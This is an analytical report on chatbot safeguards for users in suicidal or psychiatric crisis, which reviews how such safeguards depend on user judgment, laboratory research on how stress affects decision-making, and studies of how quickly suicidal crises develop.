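# Chatbot Safeguards That Do Not Rely on a Distressed User's Own Judgment

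## Which chatbot safeguards depend on the user's judgment

Chatbot companies have added safeguards for users in acute distress, from pop-ups that suggest a break to messages that alert a relative. Acute distress is a short period of intense emotional pain, fear or agitation, which may include suicidal thoughts, mania (abnormally raised mood and energy) or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). Many of these safeguards work only if the user recognises their distress and acts on it, and acute stress can weaken the ability to do either.

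Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, was sleeping badly and feeling anxious in the autumn of 2024. She moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist. She also used a prompt circulating on Reddit to make ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, play a therapist called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she told Harry about suicidal thoughts she kept from her human therapist, her parents and her best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her family learned of the conversations months later.

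ChatGPT responded to what she disclosed by advising her to talk to a therapist, consider medication, write a safety plan and call 988 (the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline). Every suggestion left the next step to her. She already had a therapist but was not telling that therapist the truth, and it is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said that the reasons for the user's reluctance to confide in anyone needed exploring. Laura Reiley, the user's mother, believes that without the chatbot more of the distress would have spilled over into her daughter's relationships with people, though nobody can test that. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those,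 63.3% had told no one that they did so, though some may well have talked to people about the distress itself.

### Four demands on a person in crisis

A safeguard may require a person in crisis to notice their state, judge it serious, want help, and act. People can fail at any of these steps, for different reasons.

Noticing that something is wrong is hardest in psychosis and mania, where the illness itself can remove insight, the recognition that one's beliefs or mood are symptoms. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm. Loss of insight appears in 22.1% of the 95 first-hand reports and in 60.0% of the 90 reports from someone else. People who send in such reports are not a random sample, so these percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general. Still, a gap between the two groups is expected, because a person without insight can't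 easily report lacking it.

Someone may also notice the signs but think they are harmless or even good. Of the same 185 reports, 60 describe grandiose beliefs and 14 describe a mission to save the world. A person with such a mission may know they have hardly slept and think the mission is worth it. Relatives can misjudge the signs too. Rottenberg's parents thought her anxiety came from job hunting, a reasonable guess given what she had told them.

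Shame or the fear of being a burden also often keeps people from wanting help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, 26% of survey respondents said they had not wanted to burden another person. Clinicians also know a pattern called help negation, in which people with worse symptoms tend to be less inclined to look for support. A safeguard that starts only when a user asks for help may therefore miss the people who need it most.

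Most chatbots respond to a first disclosure of suicidal thoughts by suggesting outside help, a safeguard that depends heavily on the user's willingness to accept it. They differ widely in what they do after the user refuses. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every conversation contained such a suggestion, nearly always in the first reply. Eight of the chatbots stopped making it after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations, while others repeated it to the end. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help included a question about what stood in the way. The study used a scripted user and accessed the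 models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so it cannot show what happens to people.

People who are willing to seek help may still not do so. Nepal and colleagues summarise earlier research in which only a minority of those who saw crisis line details while searching online about suicide went on to call. Programmes to promote help-seeking have improved attitudes towards it but have not, on average, increased help-seeking itself.

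### Three classes of safeguard

Common measures differ in how many of these four steps they leave to the user during the crisis.

| Safeguard | Notice | Judge serious | Want help | Act | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | yes | yes | yes | yes | user-dependent |
| Usage dashboard | yes | yes | yes | yes | user-dependent |
| General warning about the chatbot's limits | yes | yes | yes | yes | user-dependent |
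| Helpline banner after a disclosure | no | yes | yes | yes | user-dependent |
| Advice to call emergency services | no | yes | yes | yes | user-dependent |
| Contact named in advance | no | only beforehand | only beforehand | only beforehand | advance |
| Parental alert | no | no | no | only beforehand, to link accounts | advance |
| Refusal to give dangerous details | no | no | no | no | system-side |
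| Detection followed by a safer reply | no | no | no | no | system-side |
| Emergency referral made by the company | no | no | no | no | system-side |

A user-dependent safeguard works only if the user takes at least one of the four steps during the crisis. A break reminder appears unprompted, but it draws attention to time spent rather than state of mind, so the user has to connect the two and then want to stop. A usage dashboard, which shows time spent in the app, is weaker still because the user must first open it. With a helpline banner, the software detects the problem, but the user must do everything after that. Even accurate detection has no effect if the user reads the number and keeps typing.

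User-dependent measures may still be useful. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Reuters report. Some of them would have stopped anyway, and most were presumably not in crisis. The figure is evidence that reminders may work in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about whether they work during a crisis.

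An advance arrangement is a safeguard that the user, or a minor's family, sets up while calm to take effect in a later crisis. Mental health services have long used advance directives, documents in which people record how they want others to treat them in a crisis. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) suggests that chatbot users could similarly describe the behaviour that tends to mark a crisis for them and ask for particular responses to it, such as extra reality-checking or a nudge to speak to someone they trust. OpenAI's optional Trusted Contact feature, which can notify a person the user has chosen, is also an advance arrangement, as are the safety notifications that parents can receive through linked accounts, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes.

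Safeguards arranged in advance still depend on the user's judgment, but they use it before a crisis, when it is sounder. People who do not expect a crisis will not prepare for one. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that Trusted Contact is a small step in the right direction but leaves the responsibility with the user, who can also open another account.

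System-side safeguards are those that the model or the company carries out without any action by the user during the crisis. Most begin with a classifier, a model that estimates whether a message or conversation belongs to a category, in this case a possible crisis. Detection can change the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT is supposed to detect warning signs within a conversation and, using short notes that the system keeps for a limited time, across separate conversations. The model can then refuse the unsafe part of a request, answer the rest with care, and try to de-escalate, which means lowering the intensity of the crisis and helping the person through the next minutes. Detection can also lead to escalation, in which the chatbot hands the case to a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection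 and Clinical Escalation* studies a mental health chatbot that hands cases to clinicians.

Measures labeled "emergency help" fall into two of these classes. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT responds to the most serious risk of self-harm by directing the person to seek emergency help, but the person decides whether to do so. When OpenAI detects that a user may be planning violence, the company acts itself, for instance by revoking the user's access.

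System-side safeguards can respond only to signs of distress in the text. Rottenberg wrote openly about her thoughts, but a user who shows no such signs will not trigger a response. These safeguards can also fail without anyone knowing, as can arrangements made in advance, because most of them rely on the same detectors. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no parental alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after linking, so most of the tests probably ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. A parent who relies on alerts cannot tell whether receiving none means that nothing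 is wrong or that the system failed.

### Relying on judgment and overriding it

A safeguard that does not rely on a user's judgment need not override it. Refusing to give dangerous details requires nothing of the user and overrides little, since the person loses one answer but can still go on talking, log off or call someone. Sending the police to a user's home also requires nothing of the user, but it may override a clearly stated wish, and it brings strangers to the door. Both safeguards are system-side, but they differ in how far they go against what the user wants, so an objection to sending the police is not a reason to stop refusing dangerous details.

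Other measures depend partly on the user's judgment. A message to a contact the user named months ago may go against what they want tonight, but it follows their own earlier wish. Wilcox would like a trained human to join the conversation at some point and ask what is going on. The user would not have to initiate this, and could presumably still decline.

The Rottenberg case is difficult in this respect. In an interview with Reiley for Crisis Now, Stephanie Hepburn recalled that Reiley's newspaper essay had asked whether the programmers should have made ChatGPT report the danger to someone who could have intervened. A report would have reached people who were close by and eager to help. It would also have broken the secrecy that Reiley's daughter had kept up for months, which may have been part of why she wrote so freely. As a milder measure, the chatbot could have focused its replies on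 what was stopping her from telling her therapist, without overriding her judgment.

### How many users this concerns

The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published in October 2025. Among users active in a given week, it estimated that:

- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent;
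- 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania;
- 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the company's marker for emotional reliance, in which attachment to a chatbot comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, as NPR estimates from the company's count, the first figure is about 1.35 million people a week and the second is about 630,000. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

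OpenAI warned that the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. Because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably, and a detector that catches a useful share of real cases will also flag some false ones. The suicide figure for users also misses cases, because it counts only explicit indicators and leaves out anyone who only hinted. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) still cited that figure, 0.15%, in November 2026.

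Newer independent work suggests that estimates depend heavily on how mental health use is defined. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to make public. According to *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for clinicians, 0.21% of conversations qualified when the definition required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% qualified when any mental health content was enough. Both figures are shares of conversations, not users, and cover far more than crises, so neither can confirm or correct OpenAI's numbers.

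The team also compared the classifier with human coders on 370 conversations. The classifier flagged 87% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 95% of non-cases unflagged (its specificity). Of the conversations it flagged, 67% were real cases (its positive predictive value). A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated conversations could produce a rate close to 4.90% from those errors alone, so the higher estimate is uncertain unless the coders' sample was unusually hard to classify.

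Even the lowest of OpenAI's figures is more people each week than any team of reviewers could follow individually. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

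## What acute stress does to decision-making

Safeguards that depend on the user's judgment would be good enough if people in acute distress could judge their own state as well as they usually do. Laboratory research partly supports the intuition that they can't. Stress tends to make it slightly harder, on average, to work with several pieces of information at once and to change approach. There is much less support for the popular idea that a stressed person switches from thinking to instinct or habit.

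### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process models divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones, commonly called System 1 and System 2. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* says such models have been prominent in research on human thinking since the 1960s. In Hochman's version (*Beyond the Surface*, 2024), System 1 produces an answer immediately and without effort, from associations and whatever information comes most readily to mind. System 2 works through a problem step by step, which takes attention. It also monitors System 1's answer and may keep, change or override it, though the final answer often stays close to the first impression.

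A well-known puzzle from the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers, illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. A little arithmetic shows that the ball costs five cents, but the first answer that comes to mind is ten cents.

Yu (2016), in *Stress potentiates decision biases*, proposed a "stress-induced deliberation-to-intuition" model. In this model, stress reduces activity in the prefrontal brain regions that support executive control and increases it in deeper regions involved in quick emotional reactions, so people act on responses they have not examined. As support, Yu cited earlier experiments in which stressed people relied more on habits, adjusted their first judgments less and trusted gut feelings more in social situations. If the model is right, a chatbot user in crisis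 might keep typing because they are already typing, and pass over a helpline number because acting on it takes deliberate thought.

Tests of the idea have given mixed results. *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking* reports a drug experiment that supports it. Healthy volunteers took the cognitive reflection test after receiving a placebo, cortisol (a hormone the body releases under stress), a drug that raises another stress chemical, or both cortisol and the drug. Cortisol led to more of the intuitive wrong answers, while the other drug had no effect.

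In *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015) found no such shift. They stressed volunteers with the threat of an unpredictable electric shock and measured two biases. The framing effect is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss, and temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. The 83 people in the framing experiment and the 36 in the discounting experiment felt stressed and showed the biases, but the threat made neither bias stronger. If stress simply made people rely more on intuition, at least the framing effect should have grown.

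The brain-imaging experiment in *Making decisions immediately post-stress* involved about five minutes of stressful mental arithmetic, followed by choices between safe and risky options. Parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active during the arithmetic but not during the choices, and stressed volunteers took the safe option more often. The researchers see this as support for Yu's model, but the choices alone do not show that people deliberated less, because caution can come from careful thought as well as instinct. Other work points towards more risk-taking. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which stress affected decisions only where chasing rewards and taking risks was the worse strategy. Yu's model can explain both extra caution and extra risk-taking, which makes it hard to disprove.

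Some psychologists reject the division of thinking into two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that dual-process models group features that need not occur together. Whether a mental process is conscious does not determine whether it is intentional, controllable or efficient. A practised typist, for example, intends to write a word but does not consciously choose each finger movement. Hochman, who wants to refine the two-system view, similarly notes that picking the option one recognises is quick and effortless, yet some theorists assign it to the deliberate System 2.

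Gordon Pennycook and four other defenders of dual-process theory replied that current versions need only one defining difference between the two types of thinking, not the whole set of features. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a difference unaccompanied by any others cannot yield predictions, and so is not enough for a theory. They also quoted passages in which the same defenders described fast thinking as autonomous, undemanding and unconscious all at once.

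Designers can develop safeguards before this dispute is settled. If a person can have one of these features without the others, evidence that stress weakens one reveals little about the rest. A distressed user may answer quickly and mean every word, or think for hours and stay fixed on one conclusion. It is more useful to ask which abilities decline under stress, and by how much.

### Executive functions under stress

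Executive functions are the mental abilities people use to hold and update information in mind (working memory), switch between rules or ways of thinking (cognitive flexibility) and suppress impulses or distractions (inhibition). To test working memory, psychologists may show people a stream of letters and ask whether each one matches the letter three places earlier. A common test of cognitive flexibility has people sort cards by a rule that keeps changing. Tests of inhibition may require people to press a key at most signals but hold back at a few.

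Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. The experiments compared people's performance after a stressor, such as a mock job interview before a panel or holding a hand in ice water, with performance in a control condition. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, and a negative value means people did worse under stress.

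| Ability | Experiments | Effect of stress (g) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | −0.20 | yes |
| Working memory, demanding tasks only | subset | −0.30 | yes |
| Working memory, easier tasks only | subset | −0.05 | no |
| Cognitive flexibility | 6 | −0.30 | yes |
| Inhibition, all tasks | 22 | −0.08 | no |
| Response inhibition (holding back an action) | subset | +0.30 | yes, but disputed |
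| Cognitive inhibition (ignoring distractions) | subset | −0.21 | yes, but disputed |

These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.20 means the average stressed person does worse than about 58% of unstressed people, and a g of −0.30 means about 62%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Many stressed people therefore outperform many unstressed people. The flexibility result is also imprecise. It comes from six experiments with 280 participants, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from almost nothing to −0.58.

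The difference between easy and demanding tasks matters more for design than the average effect does. Stress clearly impaired working memory only when the task was already demanding, such as comparing each letter with one from three or more places back. Working memory also declined more under harsher stressors. Shields and colleagues rated severity on a five-step scale, from upsetting videos to a simulated prisoner-of-war experience, and each step up was associated with a further decline of about 0.13. Better-controlled experiments, such as those that excluded smokers and people on medication, also tended to find larger effects. For demanding memory tasks under the tightest controls, the estimate was −0.52.

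Single experiments can give very different results from the pooled figures. In *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016) tested 40 people and reported differences of up to 5.7 standard deviations, which would leave almost no overlap between the stressed and unstressed groups. The stressor, a timed addition task, raised the stressed group's heart rate by about 19 beats per minute but their average anxiety score by less than half a point on a scale from 20 to 80. It is implausible that such a mild stressor had effects that large, so the pooled figures are a better guide.

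Cortisol does not seem to explain the pooled effects. Across all executive tasks, stress had an effect of −0.15, while cortisol given as a drug had an effect of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People whose cortisol rose more under stress did not show larger impairments either. Shields and colleagues note that even a 10-milligram dose, small for this research, raises cortisol four to five times as much as a laboratory stressor does. The drug experiment with the cognitive reflection test is therefore weak evidence about ordinary stress.

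The results for inhibition are the most contested. Taken at face value, they mean that stressed people get better at stopping an action (response inhibition) and worse at ignoring distractions, which conflicts with the common view that stress reduces self-control. In a commentary, Dang (2017) objected that the result depended on how Shields and colleagues had sorted the tasks. Four experiments used a task in which people respond to eight of nine items and hold back for the ninth. Shields and colleagues had counted it as a test of ignoring distractions, but Dang counted it as a test of response inhibition. Reclassifying the task reduced the apparent improvement in response inhibition from 0.30 to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

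Dang also doubted that repeating a list of numbers in order, or pressing a key as soon as a signal appears, measures cognitive inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions. Without those tasks, only four experiments remained. Dang thought two of them were debatable, and the other two had small effects in opposite directions.

Shields defended the original sorting of the tasks in a *Response* (2017), citing earlier research that linked errors on the disputed nine-item task to lapses of attention rather than failures to stop. Shields also pointed out that stress had a similar effect on this task (−0.29) and the other attention tasks (−0.18), whereas its effect on tasks that measure stopping was positive (+0.30). The second argument is partly circular, because it sorts the tasks by the effect of stress and then uses the sorted tasks to estimate that effect. Shields nevertheless agreed with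 Dang that the effect on inhibition remains an open question. Shields and Yonelinas (2016) had also defended their choices against criticism from Roos and colleagues, while agreeing that the field needs more rigour. Designers should not assume that acute stress makes people either more or less impulsive.

In Dang's reanalysis, people in five experiments had only to repeat a list in order, and stress had almost no effect across the five combined (−0.06). Stress may therefore leave people able to remember a short list but make it harder for them to reason about the items on it. If so, a distressed user may have no trouble remembering a three-digit number but struggle to compare four services and pick the most suitable.

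### Goals and habits

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which people choose to get a result they want, from habits, which a familiar cue triggers whether or not they still want the result. If stress strengthens habits, a user who has turned to a chatbot every night for months might keep doing so in a crisis even after it has stopped helping.

The evidence for such a shift goes back to two experiments by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, from 2009 and 2010. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and reports an attempt to repeat both experiments as exactly as possible. Volunteers hold thin tubes between their lips and choose between symbols on a screen. Some symbols usually bring a sip of chocolate milk, and others orange juice. Once they have learned which is which, they eat either chocolate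 pudding or oranges until they are full, so that flavour loses its appeal. Psychologists call this step devaluation.

The volunteers then choose between the symbols again, but no milk or juice arrives. They cannot learn afresh from the taste, so their choices show whether they act on what they already know. Someone who is full of chocolate pudding and acts on goals should now pick the chocolate symbol less often, while someone who acts from habit will keep picking it. Volunteers in the stress group hold a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes while the experimenter watches them, films them and gives negative feedback. Schwabe and Wolf did this before the learning stage in 2009 and after the meal in 2010. In both experiments, stressed volunteers kept choosing the symbol for the food they no longer wanted more than unstressed volunteers did.

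Smeets and colleagues preregistered their replications, publicly recording their plans beforehand, and had help from the lead author of the originals. They analyzed data from 80 people in the first experiment and 95 in the second. The volunteers learned the symbols and ate until they were full, and the ice water raised blood pressure and cortisol. But even the unstressed groups did not turn away from the symbol for the unwanted food any more than from the other one. Because these groups showed no goal-directed control in the task, the experiments could not test whether stress reduces it.

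One possible reason is that the meal put volunteers off both flavours. In the first experiment, they rated both drinks as less pleasant after eating, and the two ratings no longer differed reliably. This explains the second experiment less well, because people there did like the drink that matched the meal less than the other, but their choices did not reflect this. The statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that stress made no difference, which Smeets and colleagues treat as evidence against an effect. But without a working comparison group, the replications are better evidence of problems with the method than of how stress affects habits.

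*No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which habits did appear. The 129 volunteers first learned to produce a blue or orange screen by pressing the left or right key when shown pictures. Half then went through a stressful procedure, either a mock job interview and mental arithmetic before a jury, or arithmetic with a foot in ice water. Next, everyone spent 784 trials practising one fixed key for each of eight pictures, to win money or avoid losing it. In the final stage the money stopped, and volunteers again had to produce a particular colour, which sometimes required the practised key and sometimes the other.

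People were slower and made more errors when they had to go against the practised key, so the training had worked. Stress did not change the size of this effect, and the data favoured no difference between the groups over a difference by about five to one. Stressed volunteers were slower overall, but they had already been slower before the stress began. This is a sounder test than the failed replications, but the final stage came after a ten-minute pause and all of the training, so the experiment is more informative about the aftermath of stress than about its peak.

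Stress might still push some people towards habits and not others. Researchers have proposed three characteristics that could make the difference:

- **Cortisol response.** In one earlier experiment, only people with a marked rise in cortisol became more habitual. Zwosta and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 51 stressed volunteers who had such a rise and the 58 unstressed volunteers who did not, and again found no shift.
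- **Chronic stress.** Radenbach and colleagues found that acute stress had an effect only in combination with long-term stress. Zwosta and colleagues found no such link in questionnaire scores, but volunteers screened for good health may include few people under severe long-term strain.
- **Working memory capacity.** Otto and colleagues, and separately Quaedflieg and colleagues, found signs of a shift only in people with low capacity. Zwosta and colleagues did not test this.

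Working memory has the best support of the three, since two teams found its effect using different tasks. This effect also fits the evidence that stress strains working memory, because people with less capacity would run short first. But researchers who divide their volunteers in enough ways will eventually find an effect in some subgroup by chance. The claim that stress makes people act out of habit is too uncertain to base a safeguard on.

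### Calm and intense states

People also tend to be bad at predicting how they will think and feel in a state they are not in. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap. In a "cold" state, people underestimate how much hunger, fear, pain or craving would change what they want. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* describes a study in which smokers without a craving underestimated how much they would value a cigarette when they had one. Researchers have found similar gaps for thirst and embarrassing public performances, and among people addicted to heroin.

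The gap also affects people in a "hot" state, who underestimate how much the state is shaping their preferences and so expect those preferences to last. Someone in despair may assume they will always want what they want tonight.

The empathy gap weakens advance arrangements, which rely on calm judgment. A calm user may sincerely believe that they would call a helpline if things got bad, and so leave the emergency contact blank. Calm people also underestimate how much intense states affect other people's behaviour, which can lead clinicians to undertreat pain. A product team that tests a crisis message while calm may find it easy to use and wrongly assume that a user in crisis would too.

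It is uncertain how well this finding applies to suicidal despair, because craving a cigarette is a much milder state and the smokers misjudged the value of a cigarette rather than their willingness to accept help. Still, it gives companies a good reason not to rely on what calm users, or their own staff, expect to do in a crisis.

### From the laboratory to a crisis

The people in these experiments differ from users in crisis in important ways. Shields and colleagues included only studies of people without a known psychiatric disorder. Smeets and colleagues recruited 18- to 35-year-olds and excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis in the previous three years. Zwosta and colleagues studied volunteers aged 18 to 30 who reported no illness. Older adults do not reliably show the same impairments.

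The stressors were also brief and fairly mild. Smeets and colleagues' volunteers rated the stressfulness of the ice water at 48 out of 100 in the first experiment and 45 in the second. About a third took their hand out early. A person in a suicidal crisis cannot stop the distress so easily, and it may last much longer than three minutes.

The link between harsher stressors and worse working memory suggests that a real crisis may impair thinking far more, but the stressors studied were mostly interviews and cold water, so the size of the effect in a crisis is unknown. The laboratory tasks also use letters, cards and coloured screens, which have no personal meaning for the participants. According to a leading theory that Shields and colleagues discuss, stress redirects mental resources towards its source rather than simply reducing them. A user in crisis might then think intently about the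 loss or quarrel that is hurting them, take in little else, and easily miss a helpline number at the edge of the screen. This is a plausible extension of the theory, but none of these experiments tested it.

When researchers asked, volunteers in the experiments readily reported feeling tense, uncomfortable or in a worse mood, so there is no evidence here that stress stops people from noticing that they are stressed. Psychosis and mania differ in this respect, because they can leave people unaware that they are ill. Mania fits the stress model especially badly, since a person in a manic state may feel better than ever. A simpler screen will not correct a delusion, because a delusion is not a shortage of working memory.

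The experiments excluded people with psychiatric disorders, so they cannot show how someone thinks while suicidal, manic or psychotic. That would require evidence from people in those states. Results from healthy volunteers can suggest what might go wrong for such a user, but they cannot quantify the risk.

### What the evidence supports in design

None of these experiments tested a chatbot, so any lesson for design is indirect. The best-supported lesson is to reduce the mental work a safeguard requires. Acute stress impairs working memory most on demanding tasks, so a message to a user in crisis should give one step at a time and keep whatever the user needs on the screen. Tapping a single button to start a call takes less mental work than reading a paragraph of instructions, remembering them and carrying them out in another app.

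The message should also spare the user from weighing options. A list of six services with different opening hours and eligibility rules makes the user compare them when comparing may be unusually hard. The software can do the comparison and put one suitable service first, with the others still available. The evidence on flexibility is thinner, but it suggests that a user may also struggle to think of an alternative to the plan they are fixed on, so the chatbot should raise one unprompted. These changes are worth making even if the effects of stress turn out to be small, because they barely inconvenience a clear-headed user.

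A simpler safeguard is still user-dependent, however, and the experiments on memory and flexibility have no bearing on whether a person wants help.

This research does not show that distressed people cannot make decisions. The average effects are small, the scores of stressed and unstressed people overlap heavily, and someone who loses track of a sequence of letters in a test may still know exactly whom they want to call and whom they do not. Whether a particular person has the capacity to make a particular decision is a legal and ethical question that group averages cannot settle. A company can use this research to justify asking less of a user in crisis, but not to justify disregarding what the user says they want.

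## How suicidal crises unfold and which interventions need no initiative from the person

The laboratory experiments on stress left out people in a suicidal crisis. Most evidence about that state comes from interviews with people who survived an attempt and from short surveys that people with suicidal thoughts answer on their phones. Both suggest that the most dangerous period usually lasts minutes or hours, even when the thoughts go back years. A safeguard that waits for the person to ask for help may not start in that time.

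### The time between deciding and acting

In *Characteristics of impulsive suicide attempts and attempters*, Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001) asked 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had nearly died in a suicide attempt how long beforehand they had decided to make it. Almost a quarter said less than five minutes. Another 47% said an hour or less, according to Means Matter's *When?*, a summary on a Harvard public health website.

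For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a university hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. They asked separately about the time since the first suicidal thought of that crisis and the time since the decision to attempt suicide. Two Asian studies covered the time since the first suicidal thought. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues studied about 320 people in India for *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, and Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) examined 12 years of emergency psychiatric records in northern Japan for *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*.

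| Study | People | Interval before the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | 153 | since the decision | under 5 minutes for 24%; an hour or less for 71% |
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | 82 | since the decision | 10 minutes or less for 74.4% |
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | 82 | since the first thought of this crisis | 10 minutes or less for 47.6% |
| Kattimani and colleagues | about 320 | whole suicidal process | median 30 minutes; middle half between 5 and 120 minutes |
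| Otsuka and colleagues | 2,274 | since suicidal thoughts began | same day for 59.7%; more than a week for 18.6% |

The results vary partly because researchers ask different questions, which reviews sometimes confuse. *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) reports that up to 48% of people say less than ten minutes passed between decision and act. That matches the share in the Austrian data who acted within ten minutes of the first thought, but the share who acted within ten minutes of the decision is much higher.

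A fast crisis does not seem to be limited to impulsive people. In the Austrian study, scores on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire were unrelated to how quickly the crisis developed. Even if a company knew its users' temperaments, it therefore could not use them to identify who was at risk of a sudden crisis.

People whose crisis develops quickly are also less likely to have consulted anyone beforehand. In Japan, 69.4% of those who had suicidal thoughts and made an attempt on the same day had consulted nobody, compared with 50.5% of those whose thoughts had lasted more than a week. People in the same-day group may have had no time, or no wish, to look for help.

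All of these intervals rely on survivors' memories. They may play down or exaggerate what they did, as Deisenhammer and colleagues acknowledge, and three days is long enough for a person to settle on an account of it. ScienceAlert also reported on research by the psychiatrist Ricardo Caceda in which people in a suicidal crisis tended to experience time as passing very slowly. If so, an interval that someone remembers as ten minutes may have been shorter.

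Interviews with people who made an attempt probably make suicidal crises seem shorter than they are in general. A crisis that lasts a day leaves many more opportunities for relatives, friends or chance events to interrupt it than one that lasts ten minutes, and people who are stopped before making an attempt never enter a study of attempts.

They may also be a poor guide to the crises that end in death. In Austria, people whose crisis developed more slowly were more intent on dying. In Japan, 3.3% of those with more than a week of suicidal thoughts died, compared with 1.2% of the same-day group, although there were only 36 deaths in the sample. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* describes many people who planned their deaths over long periods without those closest to them noticing.

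The clearest contrast to these short intervals comes from a Dutch study of 27 adults who had attempted suicide in the previous year. *The forever decision* (Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) found that their suicidal thoughts had begun at a median age of 15, and that most had started planning years before the attempt. These results are compatible with the Austrian ones, because Deisenhammer and colleagues timed only the current crisis, not the person's whole history. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for a decade can still go from the start of a crisis to an attempt in under an hour.

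A long history of suicidal thoughts gives other people time to help. Of the 27 people interviewed, 25 were receiving psychological care at the time of the attempt, yet when asked what could have prevented it, most said that nobody had taken their suicidal thoughts seriously enough. The sample is small, and 23 of the 27 were women, so it can't show how common such long histories are. But it suggests that users may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts many times before they are in immediate danger, and that a safeguard that acts only in the last hour would miss most of the time available to help.

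### How long intense suicidal thinking lasts

Phone surveys rely much less on memory because people report what they feel at that moment. *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, by Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, followed for 42 days 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the week before joining. An app sent them five surveys a day and, on some days, also sent bursts of six surveys ten minutes apart. Each survey asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves (desire) and how strongly they intended to do it (intent).

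In the 20,255 completed surveys, elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Ratings of desire differed in more than a third of cases even when two surveys were less than 45 minutes apart. Intent generally subsided faster than desire. A high rating of intent predicted later intent for only two to three hours, whereas desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

The estimated length of a severe state of suicidal desire depended heavily on how often the researchers surveyed people. It was 9.5 hours using only the surveys spaced hours apart, but 1.4 hours using the closely spaced bursts of surveys. With long gaps, two bad moments on either side of a calm afternoon can look like a single episode. However, each burst covered only an hour, so bursts are not well suited to measuring long episodes, and the true duration may lie in between. Six of the 31 people who ever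 reported high intent did so only during a burst.

The desire to die also tended to rise before the intent to act, and the link was strongest at a gap of two to three hours. It would therefore make sense for a chatbot to check again in the hours after a user expresses a wish to die, even if the user has denied any intention of acting.

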